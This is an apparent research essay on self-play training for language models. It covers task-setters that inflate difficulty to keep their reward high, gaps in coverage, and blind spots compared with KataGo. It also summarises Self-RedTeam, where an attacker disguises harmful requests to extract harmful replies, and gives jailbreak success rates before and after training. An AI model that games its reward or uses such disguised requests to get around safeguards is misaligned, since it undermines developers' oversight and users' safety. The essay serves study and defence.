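A task-setter with much less freedom could still get stuck on one narrow kind of task. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the task-setter can keep adding digits as the solver improves. It can also chain easy tasks together. A solver that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 13 steps about 25% of the time. If it improves to 99% per step, a chain of 138 steps brings its success rate back to about 25%. In both cases, the task-setter's reward stays high and the solver never practises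 anything else.

There is some evidence for the narrower problem. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the task-setter produced long theorems full of alternatives, which look like an attempt to adjust difficulty in one crude way. Nobody seems to have seen a language model invent the random tests. In SWE-RL's experiments, a task-setter rewarded only for producing valid bugs did almost as well as one rewarded according to the solver's success. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from so few attempts is too noisy to learn much from. If so, their task-setter may have been harmless partly because it had hardly begun to optimise its reward.

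They conclude that developers should limit this kind of self-play, base tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keep the task-setter close to its original instructions. AlphaZero's developers had no such reason to stop self-play early, because a chess player can win more only by playing better chess.

### What the generated tasks leave out

Coverage is harder to define for language models than for Go, where the rules determine which positions an opponent can create. Users can ask a language model for anything, and attackers can look for whatever the training tasks left out.

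SWE-RL shows that training on generated tasks can improve a model at other kinds of tasks. Its solver trained only on formal tests, yet it got better at fixing issues that people had described in ordinary language. But the variety of the generated tasks depended on human guidance. When told only to introduce bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced more useful bugs when told to remove large pieces of code or restore old versions.

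*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the task-setter's problems stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. Its explanation is that questions in ordinary language lack the verification that games provide. A method for keeping the problems varied raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score by 4.4 points.

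Other work from 2026 steers the task-setter with problems from outside the loop. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task if learning its solution would change the solver in roughly the same direction as learning a set of reference problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes two methods for software repair. Socratic-SWE chooses tasks in a similar way, using a trusted set of examples, while Anchored Self-Play mixes real reference examples into training to stop the generated bugs from drifting away from them. These methods seem sensible, but they bring back some of the human choice of tasks that Absolute Zero was meant to remove. Wu similarly brought human choice into KataGo's training when he added ring positions.

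*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* gives one way to think about how far practice carries over. The 2026 paper links two theorems x and y if, for every prover f in some class,

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε,

where succ is the prover's chance of finding a proof. A prover that has mastered one theorem must therefore do almost as well on the theorems linked to it. But the differences can add up. If ε is 0.02, two theorems that are 50 links apart could differ by 0.02 × 50 = 1, so a prover might always prove one and never prove the other. Practice on many closely related theorems may say nothing about a distant one.

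The usual reward for task-setters makes this problem worse. If the solver has a blind spot, it fails the tasks there on every attempt, and the task-setter gets no reward or a penalty. That makes sense for training, since such a task may be impossible and the solver has no success to learn from. But the task-setter then gets the most reward for tasks near the edge of what the solver can already do. Unlike the adversarial policy that beat KataGo, it has no incentive to look for tasks that would expose a blind spot.

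### Training a model against its own attacks

Some safety training rewards one side for making the other fail. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
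2. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A judging model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The attacker gains if it gets a harmful reply or makes the defender refuse a harmless request. The defender gains if it avoids both.

The paper proves that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. A plain refusal scores 0, so the defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything, and its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. No prompt can then lead to a score below 0, because the attacker would gain by always using that prompt, and at equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing strategy.

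The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody has shown. It also defines a reply as safe if the judging model scores it at least 0, so a harmful reply counts as safe when the judge mistakenly gives it such a score. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of disguised harmful requests, while the other three methods adapt their attacks to the model.

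| Model | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% | 76% → 66% |

The training clearly helped, and a changing opponent worked better than a fixed one. The 14-billion-parameter model gave in to 37% of the WildJailbreak attacks after self-play, compared with 51% after similar training on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic made up at most 30% of its attacks. Mickel Liu and colleagues also checked that the gains did not come only from fooling the judge used in training, by using different judges for the adaptive attacks.

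Even so, these models are far from safe against a determined attacker. The two larger ones improved least, in relative terms, against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages. Every attack in training was a single message, so poor coverage of longer attacks is a plausible reason. The models became harder to beat but remained open to attacks that training hadn't included, as KataGo did after its rounds of attack and defence.

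*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender, against each other. Developers can then reuse the attacker to test other models. A new attacker trained against the finished defender would be a stricter test.

### Exact checking and the example of Go

Mathematics and code arguably suit self-play as well as board games do. A computer can check any number of answers with little compute per answer, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on human opinion. Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero on these grounds. Lean even has an advantage over Go, because it checks a finished proof at once, whereas a move in Go can't be judged until the game ends.

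Avoiding weak verifiers and task-setters that choose tasks freely may not be enough. Go avoids both, because its rules are exact and its players are strictly opposed, yet KataGo still learned to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. Exact scoring gave it the correct result of every game it played, but didn't ensure that it played the games it needed to correct this mistake.

Blind spots are much less of a worry in mathematics, because a proof can be checked separately from the model that wrote it. If Lean accepts a proof of the intended statement, the proof is correct whatever the model's gaps. A prover that can't handle some kind of inequality will return nothing, or a proof that Lean rejects, so the user will know that it failed. KataGo has no such check on its moves during a game.

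How much a blind spot matters depends on whether an exact verifier is still available when people use the system. Mathematicians can run Lean on every proof. Programmers usually have only tests, which may accept a faulty fix. Someone who asks for advice in ordinary language usually has no verifier, and benefits from the exact checking in training only to the extent that the model's skills carry over to giving advice.

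For most of these systems, nobody can measure exploitability directly. *StratFormer* (2026) calculates it exactly for Leduc poker, which has 936 decision points, but there is no complete list of programming tasks or chatbot requests. SPIRAL is a partial exception because it uses tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which are small enough to analyse exactly. Bo Liu and colleagues report a 53.9% win rate against a Gemini model at Kuhn poker, but not how much a best response would win against their own model.

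Researchers could adapt the attack on KataGo to theorem provers. They would freeze a trained prover and train a separate task-setter to find theorems that the prover never proves. The task-setter would be rewarded only if a much weaker prover could find a proof that Lean accepts, which would rule out statements that are impossible to prove or simply too hard. If the task-setter kept finding theorems with a common pattern, the prover would have a blind spot in much the same sense as KataGo. The computation needed to find the blind spot, as a share of the computation used to train the prover, would give the first direct comparison with Go.
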